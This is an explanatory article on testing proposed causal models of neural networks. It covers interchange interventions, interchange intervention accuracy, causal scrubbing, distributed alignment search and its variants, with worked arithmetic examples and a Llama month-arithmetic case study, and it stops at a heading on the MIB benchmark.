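# Testing proposed causal models of neural networks versus discovering their high-level variables

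## Causal models, neural networks and the interchange intervention

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted automatically during training, rather than from steps a programmer wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained network gets from its input to its output. In one family of methods, which draws on the theory of causation, a researcher writes down a simple procedure that the network might be carrying out, changes part of the network's internal state, and checks whether the output changes as it should under that procedure. This tests a procedure somebody already has in mind, and finding that procedure is a separate, harder problem.

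### Two causal models of one system

A causal model is a set of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. For example, a model that adds three numbers in two steps has inputs *x*, *y* and *z*, an intermediate variable *S* = *x* + *y*, and an output *O* = *S* + *z*. On the input (1, 2, 3), it gives *S* = 3 and *O* = 6.

The model is causal because, unlike a mere list of equations, it also determines what happens under an intervention. An intervention on a variable replaces its rule with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. If *S* is set to 9 while the input stays at (1, 2, 3), the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The values of *x* and *y* remain 1 and 2, even though they no longer add up to *S*, because a variable affects only the variables computed from it. By contrast, someone who only observed that *S* was 9 would have to conclude that *x* and *y* were not 1 and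 2.

A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are its activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce for a given input. In the simplest networks, the rule for each activation is a weighted sum of activations in the layer before, followed by a fixed function. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every one of these variables exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. According to a tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab, this makes a network's behaviour in many ways easy to explain, since anyone can walk through the arithmetic. But the arithmetic doesn't answer the questions people have, such as whether the network treats all groups fairly.

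The low-level causal model is the network itself, and the high-level causal model is a simpler one, with a few meaningful variables, that somebody proposes as a description of what the network computes. An alignment assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network's activations. Formally, it sorts the activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable plus one for the leftover activations, and gives each variable's group a map from activation values to values of that variable.

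### Swapping a value between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a three-stage method: formulate a high-level model, search for an alignment, and test the alignment by experiment. Their running example is adding three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and they provide a network with three hidden neurons, small enough to check by hand. *H*₁ computes *x* + *y*, and *H*₂ passes on *z*. *H*₃ has the same incoming weights as *H*₁, so it also computes *x* + *y*, but its outgoing weight is zero. The output is *H*₁ + *H*₂.

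Suppose a researcher who cannot see any of this proposes the two-step model above and guesses that *H*₁ carries *S*. The researcher can test this with an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs. The base input, here (1, 2, 3), is the one the network is processing. The source input, here (4, 5, 6), supplies the value to copy.

1. Run the network on the source and record *H*₁, which is 9.
2. Run the network on the base, and when the computation reaches *H*₁, overwrite its value of 3 with the recorded 9.
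3. Let the computation finish. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.

The same intervention can be applied to the high-level model. On the source, *S* is 4 + 5 = 9, and copying that value into the base computation gives 9 + 3 = 12. This matches the network's output under the intervention, and neither input produces 12 alone (the base gives 6 and the source gives 15).

Guesses about the other two neurons fare worse. The last column of the table extends the test to every possible pair of inputs.

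| Neuron guessed to carry *S* | Value on base | Value on source | Network's output after the swap | Model's prediction | Agreement over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H*₁ | 3 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| *H*₂ | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 5.5% |
| *H*₃ | 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 6.7% |

Agreement on a single pair is some evidence, but a wrong guess can also produce it by chance. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, which is few enough to check them all. If the outputs agree on every pair, every setting of *S* has a counterpart at *H*₁ with the same effect. Geiger and colleagues show that a matching check for *z* at *H*₂ completes the proof that the two-step model describes this network.

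Disagreement is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether the model or the alignment is wrong. The output of 6 after swapping *H*₃ means only that they cannot both be right. Here the alignment is wrong, since *H*₁ passes. In a network that added *y* and *z* first, the model itself would be wrong.

The experimenter copies a value from a source input because nobody knows which pattern of activation in a trained network stands for "nine". If the hypothesis is right, the activation at the chosen place while the network processes a 4 and a 5 must stand for 9. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set values the model actually produces.

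However, two inputs can produce the same activation even when the high-level model assigns them different values. For example, a neuron that held *x* + *y* + *z* would have the value 6 on both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2), but *S* is 3 on the first and 4 on the second. No consistent translation from that neuron to *S* exists, so the proposed alignment fails.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom pass on every pair, so researchers report the share on which they do. This is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Write *D* for a set of pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. Write *N* for the network, with *L* the location that receives the copied value, and *C* for the high-level model. Then

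$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=C_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does addition, defines the measure in this way, as a proportion of input pairs. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues has a more general version, an expected value over any chosen distribution of interventions.

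If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. With different inputs, IIA is a stricter standard. According to the Stanford AI Lab tutorial, some networks with perfect ordinary accuracy have imperfect IIA because they compute the right answers differently from the proposed causal model.

The IIA depends heavily on which pairs are in *D*. *H*₃ has no influence on the output but still scores 6.7%, because in that share of pairs *x* + *y* is the same in both inputs and the model predicts no change. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues therefore singled out "impactful" pairs, where the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the output. On these pairs alone, *H*₃ scores zero. When the output is yes or no, chance agreement can be far higher than 6.7%, so an IIA means little unless it is compared with the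 score of an irrelevant location.

### Why a probe does not settle the matter

A more familiar way to look for a variable inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that location, but not that anything later in the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another tiny network, whose three hidden neurons hold *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z*, and whose output depends only on the middle one. A probe can predict *x* + *y* perfectly from the first neuron, yet overwriting that neuron never changes the output. A probe may also detect a different property from the one intended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that picks up on word frequency. An interchange intervention avoids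 both problems because it measures how the output changes when the content of a location changes.

The gap shows up in trained networks too. The 2021 study fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge the logical relation between two sentences, and looked for where it compares their object noun phrases. Probes found the relation between those phrases at nearly every location examined, while swaps identified only a few locations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to objects, but swapping those parts had no effect. In middle layers, swaps flipped the prediction although probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke probes down into finer features and deleted some of them from the model.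 Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the output substantially more often than deleting the same number that only the probe relied on.

Probes are still useful. A large network has an astronomical number of possible alignments, and the Stanford AI Lab tutorial recommends using probes to choose which ones to test.

### Intervene then translate, or translate then intervene

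The swap test is one application of a general condition. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail can count as models of the same system. Their answer uses two translations. One, written τ, turns a state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. The other, ω, turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed intervention *i*,

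$$\tau\big(M_{\text{low}}\text{ after } i\big)=M_{\text{high}}\text{ after }\omega(i)$$

On the left, one intervenes in the detailed system, lets it run, and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention and runs the simple model. Mathematicians say that the diagram commutes when both routes give the same result. In the addition network, overwriting *H*₁ with 9 gives an output of 12, as does setting *S* to 9 in the two-step model.

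Their own examples come from outside computing. Someone who heats a gas could calculate the new motion of every particle, about 10²² of them per litre, and then work out the temperature and pressure. Or they could reason about temperature and pressure from the start. Both methods give the same result, which justifies treating temperature as a cause. Total blood cholesterol fails this test. Trials once disagreed about whether raising it led to more heart disease or less. It is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects, so two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease. No rule based only on the total can predict the effects of both diets. A high-level variable proposed for a neural network can fail in the same way, by grouping together states that the rest of the network treats differently.

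Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformation is too permissive. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each model has only one starting condition with nonzero probability, then two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. Part of the problem is that ω can be chosen freely, so Beckers and Halpern require τ to determine it. They also require every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state, and they define a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable summarises a separate cluster of low-level variables.

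Even so, not every low-level intervention has a high-level meaning. In one of their examples, a model of 99 voters becomes a model of three voting blocs. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the bloc model, so the definition has to state which interventions it covers.

The 2021 method for networks tests for constructive abstraction, with sets of neurons as the clusters. Trained networks often spread a concept over neurons that also serve other concepts, so in the 2025 theory of Geiger and colleagues, an alignment can first re-express the activations in new coordinates, as methods that learn a subspace do. In this literature, "causal abstraction" is the general name for the relation in which interventions on the high-level model and the matching interventions on the network give matching results.

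### Exact and approximate abstraction

A high-level model can be useful without agreeing exactly with the low-level one. The ideal gas law, for example, is very useful even though it is not exactly true of any real gas. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) relaxes the condition by measuring how far apart the two routes end up. The high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if the largest distance, over all allowed interventions and starting conditions, is at most α. When α is zero, this is the same as the exact definition.

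A worst-case measure can be unreasonably strict. For example, one could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a theory of room temperature shouldn't have to cover that. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which averages over the ways somebody is likely to carry out the intervention.

IIA scores each swap 1 or 0 based only on the final output, then averages the scores. A network with an IIA of 99% may match the causal model almost perfectly, with a little noise, or it may follow a different procedure on one recognisable kind of input that makes up 1% of the sample. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way of locating variables, notes that a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

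All of these definitions, exact or approximate, take the high-level model as given. They define a relation between two models but don't explain how to derive the high-level model from the network. The relation also doesn't identify which level of description is useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components that together produce some behaviour, is a valid interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. In practice, a person chooses the high-level model. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) says that causal-abstraction analysis differs from its own approach in assuming that the researcher supplies the high-level model or the alignment hypothesis before the experiment.

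## What a test of a proposed model can confirm or reject

To test a high-level model with an interchange intervention, a researcher also has to choose, among other things, the inputs and the locations in the network to intervene on. A different choice of either can turn a pass into a failure.

### What a person decides before the first swap

Geiger's short 2023 talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, kept the order of the 2021 method, in which researchers propose a causal model, align it with the network and then test it. By then, however, gradient descent could help find the alignment.

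In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates, and a program had labelled each pair by working out the logical relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, and so on up to the whole sentence. Geiger and colleagues chose this program as their high-level model, so they already had an algorithm that solved the task and only had to test whether BERT used it. For other tasks, they suggest adapting models from linguistics and cognitive science.

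The researchers tested the program's 14 intermediate variables one at a time, each in a cut-down model that kept only the inputs, that variable and the output. Because they could not test every location, they looked for each variable only in activations above the relevant words and two special marker tokens.

Researchers also have to decide when a network's output and a high-level model's output count as equal, since the network produces scores and the high-level model produces an answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) compares them through a mapping fixed in advance, such as taking the class with the highest score.

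| What a person supplies | Adding three digits | The BERT study |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All 1,000 triples of digits | 1,000 sampled sentence pairs that BERT labelled correctly |
| Variables and their values | *S*, from 0 to 18 | The relation between two matching phrases, such as equivalence or entailment |
| Graph and rules | *x* and *y* feed *S*; *S* and *z* feed the output; both rules are addition | A tree that combines relations between words into relations between phrases |
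| Mapping of outputs | The output neuron's value is the answer | The class with the highest score is the answer |
| Places to look | Three hidden neurons | Activations above chosen tokens, in 11 of 12 layers |
| Pairs to swap | All million ordered pairs | All million ordered pairs from the sample |

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, note that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate, and that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task because one can always add useless steps. So a person has to draw up a shortlist of algorithms to test.

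### Pairs that separate rival models

For adding three digits, an alternative to the two-step model computes *y* + *z* first and then adds *x*. Both models give the right total on every input, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. An interchange intervention can, but only with a pair of inputs for which the models predict different outputs after the intervention.

For the same base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the original model predicts 12. The rival copies *y* + *z* = 11 from the source and adds the base's *x*, which also gives 12, so an output of 12 from the network would support both models equally. With the source (4, 5, 9), the original model still predicts 12, but the rival predicts 1 + 14 = 15.

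A model that adds *x* and *z* first needs yet another source to separate it from both:

| Source, with base (1, 2, 3) | *x* + *y* first | *y* + *z* first | *x* + *z* first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| (4, 7, 9) | 14 | 17 | 15 |

Write the base as (*x*, *y*, *z*) and the source as (*x*′, *y*′, *z*′). The original model predicts *x*′ + *y*′ + *z* and the *y* + *z* model predicts *x* + *y*′ + *z*′. These are equal exactly when

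$$x'-x=z'-z$$

that is, when the first and third digits change by the same amount. This happens in 6.7% of all pairs, so a random sample would separate the two models easily. But suppose that every input in the test set had the same first and third digit, like (2, 7, 2). Then the condition would hold for every pair, and no number of swaps could tell the models apart.

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then tested models for all three orders of addition, models in which one number has its own variable, and a model that adds all three numbers in a single step. At each layer, they searched for a part of the activations that could carry the proposed variable.

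Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers had its own location. By layer 11, only the single-step model still passed. Between those layers, all three partial sums had intermediate scores, with *x* + *y* the highest. Pîslar and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes the second number it has access to the first but not the third.

The single-step model scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, before the network had added any of the numbers. Its only intermediate variable is the answer itself, so a swap passes if it carries over enough information to produce the source's answer, and the three separate numbers are enough. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial, and its perfect score shows why models shouldn't be ranked by IIA alone.

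### High, chance-level and intermediate scores

When a proposed model gets a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), any rival that makes the same predictions on the tested pairs also passes. Many candidate models pass in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate.

The test also can't check any part of the model that doesn't affect the final output. Suppose a researcher adds a variable *R* = *x* × *y* to the two-step model, with nothing depending on it, and claims that *H*₃ holds *R*. *H*₃ actually holds *x* + *y*, but the claim scores 100% because copying *R* from a source never changes the model's output and overwriting *H*₃ never changes the network's output. Counting only impactful pairs, where the model predicts a changed output, removes the problem because *R* has none and so gets no score.

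If a model scores no better than chance, or a single swap fails, either the model or the alignment could be wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) accordingly defines abstraction "under" a particular alignment. Even if the model is right, the variable may be in a layer nobody examined, or spread across several neurons when the researcher overwrote only one. The Stanford AI Lab tutorial acknowledges that testing the wrong alignments can miss a causal structure that is there. To reject the model itself, a researcher needs some reason to think the search would have found the variable if it existed, such as evidence that the same search found a rival model's variable in the same network.

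Backup copies are a further difficulty because they can make a correct model score poorly. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods based on counterfactuals can miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. For example, a network might store *x* + *y* in two neurons and add *z* to whichever value is larger. The two-step model describes this network correctly. But if a researcher overwrites only one neuron, copying a 9 over a 3 has the predicted effect, while copying a 3 over a 9 has none because the other neuron still holds 9. Overwriting one neuron gives an IIA of 53% over all pairs of digits, and overwriting both together gives 100%.

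This example also shows why intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues concluded from their intermediate scores that GPT-2's middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and then built models that switch between procedures. Their conclusion may well be true, but an average score doesn't establish it, because the network with two copies follows one procedure on every input and still scores 53%.

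BERT matched the high-level model only partly, so Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. The high-level model is an exact abstraction on that group. They required at least one swap in the group to be impactful, because otherwise a group can pass trivially. In the addition task, for example, the 100 inputs with *x* + *y* = 9 form a perfect group even for the useless neuron *H*₃, since no swap among them should change anything. BERT had a sizeable group for almost all the variables. The groups were much smaller for an LSTM, an older type of network, which got 46% of the test examples right to BERT's 88%. This is decent evidence that BERT's success has something to do with the proposed structure. However, the researchers picked each group by its results, so we can't tell from its size what its members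 have in common or whether a new sentence would belong to it.

### When two inputs always agree

A model can score perfectly on every available input and still identify the wrong cause. Suppose a network has two inputs, *A* and *B*, each either 0 or 1. A neuron *H* copies *A*, and the output copies *H*. Another neuron copies *B*, but the rest of the network doesn't use it, so *A* causes the output and *B* is irrelevant. Suppose also that *A* and *B* are equal in every input tested, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

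A researcher proposes a chain in which a cause *C* sets an intermediate variable *D*, and *D* sets the output. The researcher correctly aligns *D* with *H* but mistakenly aligns *C* with *B*.

1. Without an intervention, the chain matches the network on both inputs, because *B* always has the same value as *A*.
2. On the input (0, 0), set *D* to 1 in the chain. Then *C* is 0, *D* is 1 and the output is 1.
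3. On the same input, set *H* to 1 in the network. Then *B* is 0, *H* is 1 and the output is 1, which matches again.
4. Setting *D* and *H* to 0 on the input (1, 1) also gives matching results.

The chain passes every test of its intermediate variable, so it counts as a valid abstraction on these inputs. Yet this alignment wrongly treats *B* as the cause of the output. On the new input (1, 0), the chain predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Overwriting *B* alone would have exposed the mistake, but doing so creates the input (0, 1), which the test set excludes.

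Adding the explicit condition that *A* equals *B* makes the chain's predictions correct for every input it was meant to cover, but the chain still has the wrong input as the cause. This matters because people usually want to know how a network works so that they can predict what it will do in unfamiliar cases. More generally, for any finite set of test inputs, one can construct a network that behaves as the proposed model predicts on all of them but differently on another input. To extend a result beyond the tested inputs, a researcher has to assume something about which networks are plausible.

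### How Llama works out the month

The recent paper *Arithmetic in the Wild* tests rival causal models of how Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model that Meta released in 2024, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

People came up with both hypotheses about how Llama calculates with months. One was that Llama moves around a circle of twelve months. The researchers got this idea from earlier papers, which reported that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, and that small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic compute with repeating waves. The other was that Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers thought of this when they noticed that their first results for months, weekdays and hours looked like their results for plain addition.

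Those first results came from a minimal model with three variables: the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the answer (February). For each task the researchers sampled 4,096 pairs of prompts that Llama answered correctly. They used 3,584 pairs to find the part of the activations that carried each variable, and kept the other 512 for testing. The best results came at the last token of the prompt in layer 18 of 32. The activations there carried the starting point and the offset just before the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and the answer just after it.

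| IIA at layer 18 | Starting point | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These high scores are good evidence about where Llama combines the starting point with the offset. They don't favour either hypothesis about how it does so, because moving around a circle and adding numbers both take August and six as inputs and give February as the output.

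To distinguish between the hypotheses, the researchers copied activations from one task into another, such as the activation for "6+8=" into prompts about months. If Llama uses ordinary sums, it should then answer February. These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers correctly without intervention.

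The reverse experiment copied the activation for "six months after August" into an addition prompt. A position on a circle of months cannot distinguish 14 from 2, because both are February. Llama output either the full sum, 14, or, oddly, 114 in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Even when Llama had originally given the wrong month, as with "twenty months after October", it output the correct sum (here 30) after the swap 63% of the time.

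Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Llama was right on every month question that stayed within the calendar year, but on only 55% of those that ran past December. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other. In addition, 28 neurons in layer 18 seem to do most of the adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the same block cut it only to 86%.

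The weekday results were messier. The researchers had assumed that Monday was 1, but the sums they recovered were consistently 4 too high, so they changed the numbering to make Monday 5. They inferred this shift from the swaps from weekdays into addition, then used it to predict the swaps in the opposite direction. It worked reasonably well there, which gives it some independent support. In another experiment, though, they got the most consistent results by making Saturday 0, and they do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. A person has to choose which values to assign to a variable, and here the researchers revised their choice after seeing the data.

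The case against a purely circular calculation at layer 18 is strong, particularly for months. The evidence for the full alternative is less complete because the researchers did not investigate how Llama gets from 14 to February. The proposed model does this by dividing the sum by 7, 12 or 24 and looking up the remainder in a table. The results also do not show that other language models do the same.

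### Causal scrubbing

Another way to test a proposed explanation is to make only the changes that should have no effect if it is correct. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a systematic way to do this in 2022. In the digit network, the two-step model implies that *H*₁ matters only through the value of *x* + *y*. On the input (1, 2, 3), we can replace *H*₁ with its value on (0, 3, 7), where *x* + *y* is also 3. The model gives *H*₃ no role, so we can replace *H*₃ with its value on any input. After both replacements, the output should still be 6. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes every replacement of this kind at once, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

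Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small language model's ability to continue repeated sequences, predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. A standard explanation of this behaviour recovered only 35% of the model's performance. After the researchers edited the explanation to let information flow along more paths, it recovered 86%. In a network that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84%, but a fuller one that combined them recovered 72%.

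Causal scrubbing has some of the same limitations as interchange interventions. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters everywhere permits no replacements, so it gets a perfect score. And if two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which of them the network uses.

One of its authors later wrote that the work's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that the team stopped doing interpretability research a few months afterwards. This author thinks the method makes explanations look bad because they are bad. Another researcher replied that the accepted explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same test.

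## Learning which part of an activation carries a proposed variable

A swap can fail because the researcher overwrote the wrong part of the network, and a large network has too many candidate parts to try one at a time. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where to intervene using gradient descent, the process of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks.

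### Swapping along a direction

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the later layers use only their sum. The variable then lies along the direction (1, 1). Moving the activation in that direction changes the variable, and moving it at right angles, along (1, −1), does not. The activation is (2, 0) on the base input and (0, 4) on the source input, so the variable should go from 2 to 4.

Copying one neuron doesn't achieve this. Copying only the first gives (0, 0), which sums to 0, and copying only the second gives (2, 4), which sums to 6. Copying both gives the right sum but also replaces everything else the layer holds.

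DAS changes the axes before it copies anything. It multiplies the activation by an orthogonal matrix, which describes the same activation using new axes that are still at right angles to each other. Here the right matrix is

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record both activations.
2. Multiply each by *R* to get its coordinates on the new axes.
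3. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, and keep the base's second coordinate.
4. Multiply by the inverse of *R* to return to ordinary neuron values.
5. Put the result back into the network and let the computation finish.

| | Neurons | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Source | (0, 4) | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| After the swap | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |

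The result, (3, 1), has the source's sum of 4 and the base's difference of 2. In a real network the variable may need several coordinates. If it needs *k* of them, and *R*ₖ is the first *k* rows of the matrix, the whole operation is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+R_k^{\top}R_k\,(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})$$

The space that those *k* rows span is the subspace that DAS assigns to the variable.

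Changing the axes can change whether a proposed model passes the test. The paper gives the example of a small network that computes "and" for two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20° to produce two neuron values, and it answers "true" if these add up to more than 1.8. Suppose that the first neuron carries the first input, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first neuron's value from the source to the base should change the answer to "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". If we rotate the activation back by 20° before swapping, each input has its own axis and every swap gives the predicted answer.

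### How gradient descent finds the direction

Nobody knows the right matrix in advance. DAS starts from a random one and freezes both the network and the high-level model, so that training changes only the matrix. For each pair of inputs, the high-level model supplies the answer that the network ought to give after the swap. In the notation used earlier for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), training looks for the matrix that minimises

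$$\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathrm{CE}\big(N_{R\leftarrow s}(b),\;C_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here *N* is the network after a swap in the subspace that *R* defines, and *C* is the high-level model after a swap of the variable *S*. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the answer that *C* predicts. The cross-entropy changes smoothly as the axes turn, so it can be used to find which way to turn them, while IIA can't because it only counts matches.

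With two neurons, there is only one angle to learn. If the network outputs the sum, the high-level model predicts 4 for the pair above. Swapping along the first neuron's axis, at 0°, gives an output of 0. Turning the axis to 30° gives 2.4, to 45° gives 4, and to 60° gives 5.4, so each small turn towards 45° brings the output closer to the prediction.

One pair of inputs isn't enough to identify the direction, though. A swap along (−1, 2) also gives 4, because that direction points straight from the base activation to the source activation, so the swap copies the entire source. A second source activation, (4, 4), rules out this direction because the output should be 8 and the swap gives 3.2.

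The main early test was a puzzle that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the answer is "true" if *w* = *x* and *y* = *z*, or if neither equality holds. The researchers trained a small network to solve it perfectly. Their proposed model computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. They used this model to label 640,000 training examples for DAS. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with an IIA of 100%, while a search through groups of neurons had reached only 60%. A rival model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object stayed at about 50%, which is chance. These scores come from the same pairs that trained the alignment, but the result is convincing because the network is so small and the gap so wide.

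### Learning the size of the subspace

In the original version, a person chooses the layer, the token and the number of coordinates. For a layer with 1,024 neurons, this could mean running DAS 1,024 times, once for each possible size. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with a method called Boundless DAS. It gives each coordinate on the new axes a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that coordinate comes from the source. For variable *j*, the weight of coordinate *i* is

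$$m_{j,i}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-i}{\beta}\right)$$

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries *b*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ₊₁ and close to 0 elsewhere. Training moves the boundaries along with the axes and gradually lowers β, which makes the steps sharper, and at test time every weight is rounded to 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if a price fell between two given amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. They wrote four high-level models that each solve the task perfectly.

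| Proposed intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with random axes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| The interval itself | 72% | about 60% |

The top two models are clearly better, and they are compatible because one is a less detailed version of the other. Successful alignments needed only 5–10% of the activation for each variable, and they also worked on new prompts. An alignment for the lower-bound check, learned with prices between $5.49 and $8.49, scored 95% when the bounds were $2.51 and $5.51. Alignments for the two-check model scored 83% both when irrelevant text came before the question and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". These results are better evidence than the original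 scores, because a subspace that merely pushed Alpaca towards the word "Yes" would have failed.

But Boundless DAS didn't generate any of the four models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they are "limited by the space of causal models we think to test".

### Separating one attribute from another

DAS searches for a subspace where a swap changes the answer as predicted, but the same swap may also change other things. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, occupations and physical objects. For example, copying the continent from a prompt about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from Europe to Asia, but the same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French.

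They scored how often a swap changed the attribute it should (Cause) and how often it left the others alone (Iso), and averaged the two. Their multi-task DAS trains on both aims at once. For a target attribute *A*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{A'\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A')$$

where *n* is the number of other attributes. Every term is a cross-entropy, like the one in ordinary DAS. On Llama2-7B, multi-task DAS scored 60.1% on entities it had not trained on and 65.6% on new prompts, against 56.5% and 57.3% for DAS. These are modest scores, since an intervention that did nothing would fail most Cause tests and pass every Iso test, for an average of at least about 50%.

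With every supervised method Huang and colleagues used, changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. Llama may not store the attributes in each pair separately. If so, the list of attributes that people drew up divides the information more finely than the network does.

### Choosing the tokens

In multi-task DAS, a person still had to choose the token, usually the last one in the entity's name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to make this choice. The hypernetwork takes a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on both prompts. It then selects which tokens to swap and adjusts the subspace to suit the concept. With "Vienna is in" as the base and "I love Paris" as the source, the swap should copy the country from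 "Paris" into the last token of "Vienna", so that the model answers "France".

On the RAVEL tasks with Llama3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation, and the researchers still ran it separately at each layer to find the best layer.

The added freedom could have let the hypernetwork score well without finding a subspace for the concept, by checking whether the base prompt asked about the target attribute and intervening only if it did. Sun and colleagues blocked this shortcut by hiding the relevant part of the prompt from the hypernetwork. For city names made of three tokens, it tended to copy from the last token of the source's name into the second-last token of the base's name. A version that had to treat both prompts alike averaged only 76.9%, mostly because it did much worse on verbs. So at least for verbs,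 the gain depended on reading the concept from one kind of place and writing it to another, which makes it harder to tell where the model stores the concept.

*PLOT* speeds up the search for a location in another way. It records a signature of the effects of intervening on each proposed variable and each site in the network. It then matches the variables' signatures to the sites' signatures using optimal transport, a method for pairing up distributions with the least total mismatch. Here too, researchers must supply the proposed variables.

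### How the methods compare on MIB

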